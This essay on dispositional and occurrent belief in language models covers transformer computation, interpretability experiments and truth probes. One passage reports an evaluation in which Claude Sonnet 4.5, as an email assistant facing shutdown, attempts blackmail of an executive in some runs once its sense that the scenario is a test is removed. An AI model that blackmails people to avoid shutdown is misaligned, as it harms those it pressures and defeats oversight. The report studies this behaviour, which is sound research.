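# Dispositional and occurrent belief in language models

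## What belief is, and how a language model computes

Philosophers of mind use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) doesn't imply faith or hesitation, as the everyday word often does ("I believe the shop shuts at six"). It also covers mundane beliefs, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. The thing believed is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition in two languages. Belief is only one of the attitudes a person can take to a proposition. For example, a farmer can hope that it will rain while his neighbour believes that it will.

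Belief differs from hope mainly in what it does. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. She would not have gone there for a beer without that belief. Evidence typically produces beliefs, which then serve as premises in reasoning and guide action. A state with these causes and effects has the functional role of belief. We can ask what a language model believes in this functional sense without settling whether it is conscious.

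A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People who use or check these programs often say that a model "knows" or "believes" something. This can mean that the proposition is active in the model's computation at that moment (an occurrent belief), or that the model would reliably affirm the proposition and act on it, whether or not it is active now (a dispositional belief). If a model would reliably affirm and act on a proposition that played no part in what it has just written, the belief is dispositional but not occurrent.

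### Beliefs at the front of the mind and beliefs held asleep

The distinction between dispositional and occurrent belief comes from the human case, where it is close to common sense. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) notes that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought crosses his mind only now and then. He has the belief occurrently when the thought crosses his mind and dispositionally the rest of the time. (Chalmers suggests that "judgment" may be a better word for the occurrent state.) Many ordinary statements work this way. For example, "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina naps, but only if there are conditions under which she would run one. Likewise, anyone who ascribes a belief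 to a sleeper is committed to a claim about what the sleeper would think or do when awake.

Nearly every philosopher accepts that most beliefs are inactive most of the time. Dispositionalism is the much stronger claim that believing something consists in having a pattern of dispositions, whatever mechanism produces them. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) defends a version of it. For example, suppose an alien named Rudolfo comes to Earth and works as an American tax lawyer. Nobody has looked inside his head, and perhaps nothing in there resembles a stored sentence. If he files his clients' returns by April 15 and worries when their paperwork is late, a dispositionalist would say he believes the returns are due by that date.

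According to representationalism, the rival theory, believing something requires an internal state that carries that content and plays the right role. A robot might meet this requirement by storing a line of machine code that means "the chemical formula for water is H2O" and retrieving it when someone asks what water is made of. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, hold a theory of this kind and reject dispositionalism, but they can still explain how a sleeping person has beliefs. On their account, the mind literally stores beliefs, in the same sense that a computer stores data. Stored beliefs remain during sleep and become occurrent when retrieved.

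So a person can accept dispositional beliefs without being a dispositionalist. A strict dispositionalist, however, may have to deny that there are occurrent beliefs. Harry's passing thought about a tie is an event, not a disposition, so on the strict view it manifests his belief but is not itself a belief.

A chess program illustrates where the theories disagree. Suppose it nearly always brings its queen out early, although no line of its code means "get the queen out early" and no one could quickly derive that rule from the code. The habit results from many other instructions. Few philosophers would credit such a program with beliefs, but a person's mind could work in the same way, and then representationalists face an awkward choice. They can deny the belief and ignore a stable pattern in what the person does, or grant it because of that pattern alone and concede most of what dispositionalists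 want. The problem is less unusual in language models, because nobody writes propositions into them at all.

### Where a belief could be in a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units with connections between them. The strengths of these connections are called weights, and training adjusts them when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The training procedure gives the model the opening of a passage, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual token, and changes the weights slightly so that the same opening would give the actual token a higher probability. Further training favours the kinds of answer that people rate highly. After that, the weights stay the same across conversations.

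Training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to continue prompts about France correctly. No step in this procedure writes "Paris is the capital of France" to a designated location. The weights then hold information about Paris, whether or not any prompt ever brings it out, but calling that information a belief is a further claim.

A language model processes a prompt in a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input text to a probability distribution over the next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) follows the prompt "New Orleans is in" through the network. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "Orleans" receives information from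 "New". A small network then transforms each vector separately. The prediction depends only on the last token's vector at the last layer, so any information that affects the prediction has to reach that vector. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The temporary numbers the network computes during the pass are its activations.

The network only outputs a probability distribution over the next token. Separate software picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 forward passes, and a proposition that is active in one of them need not be active in the next. This selection also introduces chance. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 after a question about the capital of France, plain random sampling will begin the answer with a different token about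 once in fifty tries. Whether a model reliably affirms something therefore depends on its replies over many runs, and a single reply is weak evidence of it.

To compute every pass from scratch would be wasteful, because the vectors for earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives. Attention needs two things from each earlier token: a key, which helps to settle how much a later token draws on it, and a value, which carries the information that moves. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, in which one forward pass computes the keys and values for the whole prompt and each generated token then adds a new pair. The software keeps them all in what engineers call the key-value cache. In the notation of *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), the output of one attention unit at token *t* is

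$$\mathbf{o}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the value from token *j* and $\alpha_{tj}$ is the share of attention that token *t* gives it. A value in the cache contributes to this sum only in proportion to its share. A model could encode something about a piece of software while processing the prompt, and keep it in the cache from then on, with almost no effect on the sentence it is now producing.

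The cache is specific to one conversation. Its vectors derive from the context and are separate from the learned weights, as *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Some recent models also carry a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that every token updates and in which contributions from many tokens mix. If the service keeps using that state, deleting a fact from the visible text does not remove the fact's contribution to it. The "memory" of a commercial assistant is simpler. The service saves facts about the user and adds them to the prompt of later requests. Without something like this, nothing from one conversation carries over to the next.

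A belief could be in the weights, in the text and cached state of a conversation, or in the activations of one pass. Chalmers puts dispositional attitudes in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. This is a fair first sketch, but the cache fits neither category well, because it stores the results of past activity for later use. The sketch also leaves out a difference from human sleep, which is that a sleeping brain stays active, whereas a language model computes nothing when it has no request to process. If believing required activity, the model would believe nothing between requests and would have to acquire its belief about Paris again each time somebody mentioned France.

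### A library with a known flaw

Suppose a developer asks a language model for a software library (a package of ready-made code) to open documents that strangers upload to a website. The model recommends one and writes the code to install it. The library has a known security flaw, which the model does not mention. If the developer had asked whether the library was safe, the model would have mentioned the flaw.

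The example is invented, but models do make recommendations like this. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), a study of ten models, found that they routinely specify library versions that are vulnerable, incompatible or both. Version 2.31.0 of the Python library requests was among the most frequent vulnerable choices for at least nine of the ten. The study attributes the pattern to training data, because older versions appear in far more of the text and have also had more time to accumulate unpatched vulnerabilities. A count of bad recommendations doesn't show whether a model would have named the vulnerability if asked, but in the invented example we assume that it would.

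The developer sees one recommendation and cannot tell which of four cases produced it.

1. The proposition that the library has this flaw is active while the model writes, and it affects the recommendation. The model might add a setting that switches off the vulnerable feature without explaining why, or it might pick the library because of the flaw.
2. The proposition is active but has no effect. Without it, the model would have written the same words.
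3. The proposition is not active in any of the forward passes that produce the recommendation. The information is in the weights, and a direct question would bring it out at once.
4. The model could work out that the library is flawed only by reasoning at length. It would have to recall that the library contains an older component, recall which versions of that component a security notice covers, and check one against the other.

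In the last case, a reasoning system answers the direct question by first writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought. Each step is added to the context and becomes input to later forward passes. The conclusion may become active for the first time only because somebody asked the question.

In which of these cases did the model believe, as it made the recommendation, that the library was unsafe? Where the flaw was active but changed nothing, the model's state lacked much of what made Sydney's thought about the beer a belief. The case where the flaw stayed in the weights resembles an example that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take from Schwitzgebel, in which a driver gets an email about a closed bridge, sets out for the bridge anyway, and remembers only on approaching it. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no clear answer to whether such a driver believes the bridge is closed, while Quilty-Dunn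 and Mandelbaum think the driver had stored the belief but failed to retrieve it. Similarly, the model would have affirmed the flaw but did not act on it, so even the dispositional standard, which requires both, doesn't readily settle whether it believed the library was unsafe.

It is even harder to decide whether someone already believes a conclusion that takes long reasoning to reach. People do seem to believe some things they have never considered, such as that there are fewer than eleven planets, but they can infer this instantly from what they already think. When the inference is slower, it is more natural to say that they are disposed to believe the conclusion, meaning that they are ready to form the belief once the question comes up, though there is no sharp line between fast and slow inferences.

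Herrmann and Levinstein give two practical reasons for caring about what a model believes: to find out whether its stated justification matches how it reached its recommendation, and to detect deception. Both apply to an overseer, the person or system that checks a model's work. A good enough reading of the activations could reveal a flaw that was active while the model wrote, but the overseer may find an inactive flaw only by thinking to ask about it.

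## Occurrent belief as a proposition active in a forward pass

Chalmers's example of an occurrent state is judging that France has won more medals than Australia. If a language model made this judgment, it would belong to the activations under his division between weights and activations. But activations also contain information that nobody would call a belief, such as the part of speech of the current word, so we need a way to identify which activations count as occurrent beliefs.

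A language model occurrently believes a proposition *p* in a given forward pass if three conditions hold:

1. Content: some pattern in the activations of that pass carries the content *p*.
2. Acceptance: the model treats *p* as true, and does not merely register that somebody mentioned it or suppose it for the sake of argument.
3. Use: the pattern contributes to the output of the pass.

We can make the use condition more exact. Let $x$ be the text so far, $a$ the pattern, and $P(y \mid x)$ the probability that the network gives to the next token $y$. Now replace $a$ with a different pattern $a'$, leave everything else at that point in the network alone, and let the pass continue. The pattern contributes if, for some token $y$,

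$$P(y \mid x;\ a \to a') \neq P(y \mid x)$$

Nearly any change shifts some probability at least slightly, so a researcher has to set a threshold. The choice of $a'$ also matters. Random noise might break the network, whereas replacing "the library is flawed" with "the library is sound" tests whether the content makes a difference. Even a good replacement can miss a contribution, because the network may use a second copy of the information once the first is removed.

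Under this definition, something stored in the key-value cache can be part of an occurrent belief in a later pass only if attention uses it in that pass.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Active concepts do not by themselves determine which proposition is active. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". In the library example, an overseer might find that "library" and "flaw" are active while the model writes its recommendation. The model could be representing that the library has a flaw, that it has no known flaw, or that its latest version repairs one. These propositions would justify different recommendations, so the content condition requires something in the activations that distinguishes them.

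A proposition can also be active without being believed. Someone who supposes that it is raining, in order to conclude that the match will be off if it rains, represents the proposition that it is raining without believing it. A person can also want a proposition to be true, or give it a probability of one in four, without believing it. Likewise, a developer might tell the model that a colleague considers the library safe, or ask for a short story in which it is safe. To respond sensibly, the model has to represent the proposition that the library is safe, but it need not accept it as true.

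Accepting a proposition may differ from supposing it in one of two ways. The activations may contain a separate feature that marks the proposition as accepted. Some researchers look for this feature with probes, small classifiers that they train to separate true sentences from false ones. Alternatively, acceptance may lie in how the network uses the proposition. A person who only supposes that it is raining works out what would follow if it were, while a person who believes it also picks up an umbrella.

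The second answer is awkward for anyone who wants to define occurrent belief without mentioning dispositions. A forward pass produces a single probability distribution, and a model that supposes it is raining may give the same next word as one that believes it. To tell them apart, we would have to ask what the model would have done with a different prompt. The state can still be occurrent, just as a vote happens at a particular moment even though it is a vote only because of what officials would do with it afterwards. But the state's status as a belief may depend partly on dispositions.

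### The argument that only active states are beliefs

Some people may want to go further and say that occurrent beliefs are the only beliefs a language model has. The argument for this is short:

1. Beliefs explain particular outputs.
2. Only what is active in a forward pass explains the output of that pass.
3. So only active states are beliefs.

The library example shows the appeal of this view. If information about the flaw stayed in the weights while the model recommended the library, saying that the model believed the library was unsafe doesn't explain the recommendation and, if anything, makes it more puzzling. Sydney's belief about the beer, by contrast, explains why she walked to the fridge.

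However, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Smoke alarms wake people, and only a sounding alarm wakes anybody, but a silent alarm is still a smoke alarm. For the conclusion to follow, the first premise would have to be that a state is a belief only while it is explaining an output. That premise is very close to the conclusion, and anyone who thinks Harry still dislikes plaid ties while he is busy with something else will reject it.

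The first premise also leaves out some of what beliefs explain. Suppose a model names Paris as the capital of France in ten thousand separate conversations. Each conversation has its own activations, which play no part in the next one, so explaining the answers by activations alone would make them ten thousand separate facts. The conversations share the same weights, which are also the reason to expect the same answer in the next conversation.

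As for the second premise, weights help to cause every output. If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is a token's vector at layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside what attention brings in from other tokens, the next layer computes something of the form

$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell+1} = \mathbf{h}_\ell + f_\ell(\mathbf{h}_\ell;\, W_\ell)$$

where $W_\ell$ stands for that layer's weights. Changing $W_\ell$ can change the output just as changing $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ can. A defender of the argument could reply that the weights are only a background condition, like the oxygen in the room when somebody strikes a match. They are the same for every prompt, so they can't explain why one prompt led to a warning and another did not.

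This reply works when we compare two prompts. But we might instead compare two models on the same prompt, one trained before a security notice about the library came out and one trained after. If only the newer model gives a warning, the explanation starts with its weights. So the second premise is true for some comparisons and false for others. The defender is still right that information doesn't count as a belief just because the weights that store it take part in a computation. The weights that hold information about Paris may well take part in a pass about software, but it would be silly to explain the recommendation by what the model believes about Paris.

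The conclusion also implies that a model's beliefs would come and go from one token to the next. In a 300-token answer, a model might believe at token 40 that the library is flawed, stop believing it at token 41 and believe it again at token 90, without having learned or forgotten anything in between. This is harder to accept than a model believing nothing between requests, which a defender might accept because a computer that is switched off isn't calculating anything either.

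We can avoid the problem by using Chalmers's preferred word, "judgment", for the active state and keeping "belief" for what persists. Judgments then explain particular outputs, and beliefs explain why the model makes the same judgment whenever the subject comes up. This keeps what is right in the argument, because a model that recommends the library without considering the flaw has made no judgment about the flaw, even if it believes the flaw exists.

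This dispute is largely about a word, since two people could agree on every fact about the activations and weights and still use "belief" differently. But it is useful to distinguish judging from believing, because a language model can more easily judge something without going on to believe it than a person can. A person who judges that a bridge is closed usually goes on believing it. When a model makes a judgment, its weights stay the same, and the judgment can affect later passes only through the text and cached state of that conversation.

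### Competing answers while a model reasons

Whether models have states that meet the three conditions is partly an experimental question. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, approached it by giving models a reason to doubt their usual answers. In one example, the prompt cites the BBC as claiming that the capital of France is New York, and then asks for the capital of France. They define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in the activations in response to an input, so the model can have two competing beliefs, Paris and New York.

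To measure the strength of a belief, they copied a vector from the model as it reasoned towards its answer. They then pasted the vector into a separate run on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the vector for "x". They did this at several layers of the second run. If any of the resulting texts mentioned Paris, the vector scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. For a generated text $g$ of $|g|$ tokens and a network with $L$ layers, the dominance of a belief $b$ is the average score:

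$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(\mathbf{h}_i^\ell, b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i^\ell$ is the vector at token $i$ and layer $\ell$, and $\psi$ is its score. The dominance of the true answer minus that of the false answer is a number between −1 and 1, positive when the true answer dominates. For the reported results, the researchers used a band of middle and upper layers and only tokens where at least one of the two answers appeared.

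They ran this on two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, with 300 factual questions that each model answered correctly when nothing contradicted it. The medians were as follows.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer in a neutral sentence ("Ankara is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
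| The false answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, credited to a reliable source such as an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The gap between the neutral sentence and the statement of fact is the most relevant result for the acceptance condition. Both put the false answer in the prompt, but the statement of fact moved Gemma's median by a further 0.69 and Llama's by 0.28. The measure therefore reflects more than the presence of the words in the prompt, but it may still not measure acceptance. A model given a false answer to the question it is asked may discuss that answer, and if it spends three sentences rejecting New York, it will have New York in its activations throughout.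 Averaging over the whole text dilutes a passing mention, as the researchers intended, but it wouldn't dilute a long rebuttal.

To test the use condition, they took a vector encoding the answer the model had not chosen and added it to the activations at regular intervals while the model reasoned. They then measured how often this moved the gap between the two answers' scores in the intended direction at the point where the model had to answer. Chance would give 50%. On factual questions, adding the vector for the false answer moved the gap as intended in 85.4% of cases for Gemma and 75.5% for Llama. Adding the vector for the true answer did so in 66.7% and 83.3%. On a second task, in which the model had to work out what a pronoun referred to, the rates ranged from 67.3% to 82.6%.

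These rates don't measure how often the model changed its answer. If Paris led New York by nine points before the intervention and by eight after it, the trial counts as a success, even though Paris is still the model's answer. The model also kept generating text during the intervention, so some of the effect may have come through that text rather than directly through the activations.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether the same states could affect a different kind of output. They showed each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the answers had been, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new questions. On factual questions, Gemma's labels were correct 42% of the time for the false answer and 48% for the true one, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers injected a vector for the false answer without changing the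 text, Gemma gave that answer the highest label on 47% of questions, up from 17%. On the pronoun task, Llama did barely better than chance, and the injection had no effect.

Altogether, this is decent evidence that the models have active states that help determine their answers. But representing Paris is different from representing that Paris is the capital of France. In this experiment, the question supplies the rest of the proposition, and much the same vector might appear if somebody asked which city has the Louvre. The averages also cover a whole stretch of reasoning, so they can't show what the model believed in any one pass.

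### Reading and swapping concepts inside a pass

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked at the scale of single passes. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change to a token's vector would affect the network's final-layer vectors at that token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

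$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Applying $J_\ell$ to a vector, and then the network's usual conversion into token scores, gives a ranked list of the words that the vector would dispose the model to say, now or later, on average across many contexts. So the tool identifies a state that is active now by what it would tend to make the model say in other circumstances. The J-space is the part of the activations that a small number of these word directions can describe. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

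In their simplest demonstration, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the components for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of each vector unchanged, the model's top answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this, the swap made the new concept's answer the top answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

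To check whether the direction for "ant" simply has some "6" mixed into it, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. The concept swap comes much closer to meeting the use condition than a shifted average does, because the change is specific and the new answer makes sense.

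The same active state can also affect one output but not another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and found "Spanish" in the lens whatever the task. They then swapped it for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish. Over eight passages, the swap nearly always changed the reports and inferences but had little effect on the continuations.

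So we can't simply ask whether the model occurrently believed that the passage was in Spanish. The state in the J-space met the use condition for the question about authors but not for the continuation. The continuation must have depended on information about the language in another form, outside the part that the researchers changed. If swapping a pattern has no effect, the model wasn't using that pattern, but it may still have been using the same content somewhere else.

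Information can also guide an output without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, though no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping any number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the width of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

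While the model was breaking lines, some pattern carried roughly the content that the line was 46 characters long, and the output depended on it. It is more doubtful that the model met the acceptance condition for believing this. We normally expect someone who takes a proposition to be true to be able to use it as a premise for other conclusions, and as far as the experiment shows, this pattern affected little besides line breaks. It seems better to say that the model had information about the width and formed a judgment only when a question required one. Otherwise, we would have to credit models with a huge number of occurrent beliefs about spacing and grammar.

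Anthropic's summary of the research lists the recall of simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but the detailed results are more mixed. With the strongest J-space directions removed, Sonnet 4.5 kept its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answers itself. Whether a model needs a verbalizable state to recall that Paris is the capital of France may depend on whether it has to produce the answer or choose it from a list.

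These experiments also give some idea of how quickly active contents change. The researchers had a model read lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which words were in the lens. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present, and older ones dropped out. Words from the same category stayed active long after the model had read them, but when a list of animals turned into a list of colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. If propositions behave in the same way, someone who counts only active states as beliefs would have to say that a model loses many of its beliefs whenever the subject changes.

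At least for some inputs, a concept becomes active at a fairly definite point rather than by degrees. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed a theory of how information becomes available throughout the brain, asked in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) whether contents enter the J-space all at once or gradually. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input vectors for pairs of countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were mostly close to those for one country or the other.

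The content condition remains the weakest part of the case. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens treats the J-space as a collection of separate concepts. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. In the external commentary, Butlin and three co-authors suggest that the model may have distinct representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. A lens built from single words could miss that difference. Researchers could test for this difference by swapping the roles in "the dog chased the cat" while keeping both animals active, and checking whether the model's answers about who ran away changed to match.

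The nearest thing to a whole proposition comes from a test of the model's behavior. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on. Without any intervention, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for a set of such words, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

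This can naturally be described as an active belief that the scenario was not real, which helped to restrain the model, though in most runs it refrained even without that belief. The evidence that the model accepted the proposition is that it wrote as much in its reasoning and behaved differently when the researchers removed the state. The word "fake" in a readout is not enough to show this, because it fits "this is fake" and "is this fake?" equally well.

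## Four standards for a belief representation, and which kind of belief they test

A researcher who finds a promising pattern in a model's activations still has to decide whether it is a belief or something else, such as a question, a supposition or an association between words. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and they think the better a pattern meets all four, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

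### Why look inside the model

Many theories of belief don't require anything in particular inside the believer. Decision theorists, for example, work out what people believe from what they choose. If Sydney would rather have a dollar if there is beer in the fridge than a dollar if there is milk, she presumably thinks beer is more likely. With a suitable payment scheme, we can even get a number out of her. Suppose she announces a probability $x$ that there is beer, and we pay her $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if there is and $1-x^2$ dollars if there isn't. If the probability she really gives it is $p$, she expects to earn

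$$E(x) = p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)(1-x^2)$$

The slope of this function is $2(p-x)$, so she expects to earn the most by announcing exactly $p$.

This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein also think that a model's behavior provides little evidence about its beliefs, because it only produces probability distributions over tokens. But researchers can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and run the same prompt again. So Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false (or with some level of confidence) and helps determine the output. Their reasons are specific to language models and partly practical, so they needn't deny that Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, has beliefs regardless of what is in his head.

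The usual tool is a probe. In the simplest version, a researcher feeds the model true and false sentences one at a time and records the vector $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token of each, at some layer. The probe is a single direction $\mathbf{w}$ in the space of these vectors, which the researcher adjusts until

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}}$$

is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. The probe has no access to the sentences themselves. If it works well, researchers call $\mathbf{w}$ a truth direction. They often score probes by AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means that the probe gets every pair the wrong way round.

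### Accuracy, and the trouble with "not"

Accuracy requires that what we decode from the pattern is mostly true on questions we would expect the model to know the answer to. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it does well, and true beliefs can explain this. If what we decode were mostly wrong and this made no difference to the model's performance, we would have little reason to call it belief. We would interpret a speaker of an unknown language similarly, by assuming she is right about whether it is raining before we try to work out her views on monetary policy.

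Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, since bad data could mislead it about almost anything. They decided against this because it is much harder to test whether a belief is reasonable than whether it is true.

To test accuracy, researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Such sentences also tend to be easy to verify online and to match what most Westerners believe. A probe that detects one of these properties could score as well as a probe that detects truth, so accuracy alone isn't enough.

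Herrmann and Levinstein had found a failure of this kind in earlier work. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had built probes that did very well on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. This is close to chance, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

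Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They found that models separate true from false sentences along two directions, and approximated the vector for a sentence as

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average vector for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $\mathbf{t}_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence, while $\mathbf{t}_P$ points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

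On affirmative sentences, truth lies along $\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P$, so a probe that trains only on those will point roughly that way. On negated sentences, truth lies along $\mathbf{t}_G - \mathbf{t}_P$. The overlap between the two is

$$(\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P)\cdot(\mathbf{t}_G - \mathbf{t}_P) = \lVert\mathbf{t}_G\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{t}_P\rVert^2$$

If the two directions are equally strong, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $\mathbf{t}_P$ is stronger, the probe labels negated sentences backwards. The general direction doesn't have this problem. In LLaMA3-8B, it separated true from false sentences, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on German sentences and on sentences joined by "and" or "or".

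Both kinds of failure occur in practice. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed the two directions through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe for affirmative sentences about cities labelled almost all the negated ones incorrectly, and $\mathbf{t}_P$ was much stronger than $\mathbf{t}_G$ at layer 7. The two were about equal by layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, and $\mathbf{t}_G$ was stronger in later layers. So the two-dimensional subspace seems to be a temporary stage in the computation. Early layers may mainly represent how closely words such as "Beijing" and "China" are associated, a possibility Marks and Tegmark (2023) raised in *The Geometry of Truth*, with "not" taking effect later.

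More capable models also do better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes failed to generalize to negated sentences on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. So the negation problem no longer shows that models lack a representation of truth, though it does show that a probe can perform well while detecting something else.

### Coherence

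Coherence requires that the beliefs we decode fit together. If a probe indicates that the model believes Paris is in France, it should also indicate that the model disbelieves that Paris is not in France. It should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein also want the method to work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Without coherence, it is hard to say what the model believes. For example, it might seem sure that seven is larger than two but doubt that two is smaller than seven.

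Researchers can test coherence without knowing any of the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to train probes without labelling any sentences as true or false. But many things besides belief are coherent. The sentences that would be true if Napoleon had won at Waterloo, for example, are consistent with each other, and most of them are actually true, but a model that represents them needn't believe that Napoleon won.

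Actual models also fall short on coherence. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took true and false statements and added typos, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then trained new probes on the altered sentences, so a low score can't simply mean that the old probe failed to transfer. On simple facts, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or above and fell as the sentences became less like ordinary text. Models from all four families tested showed the same pattern, and in Llama 3.1 8B it persisted even for questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form.

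This is evidence against coherence, but it is unclear what kind of failure it reveals. Suppose Harry reads a badly misspelt sentence about plaid ties and can't make out what it means. He won't judge it to be true, but he still believes that plaid ties are hideous. Likewise, a model might have the information that Paris is in France and fail to connect a strangely worded sentence to it. The probe detects only whether the model made the judgment.

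### Uniformity

Uniformity requires one decoding method to work for every subject. If truth lay along some direction for sentences about cities and along the opposite direction for sentences about numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two methods. Their stated motive is practical. Probes are most useful where we don't already know what the model believes, and we can use them there only if they work outside the subjects on which we trained them. A model might instead track truth differently for different subjects, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. Uniformity alone also isn't enough to show that a representation is a belief, since a model might represent whether a sentence is grammatical in the same way for every subject.

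Recent results on uniformity are mixed. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven sets of questions to train probes to detect whether a model's own answers were correct. Probes for different sets of general-knowledge questions worked on each other's questions, but probes for biology and mathematics didn't transfer well. Most pairs of probes had nearly orthogonal directions. Training on six of the sets didn't solve the problem of transfer to the seventh.

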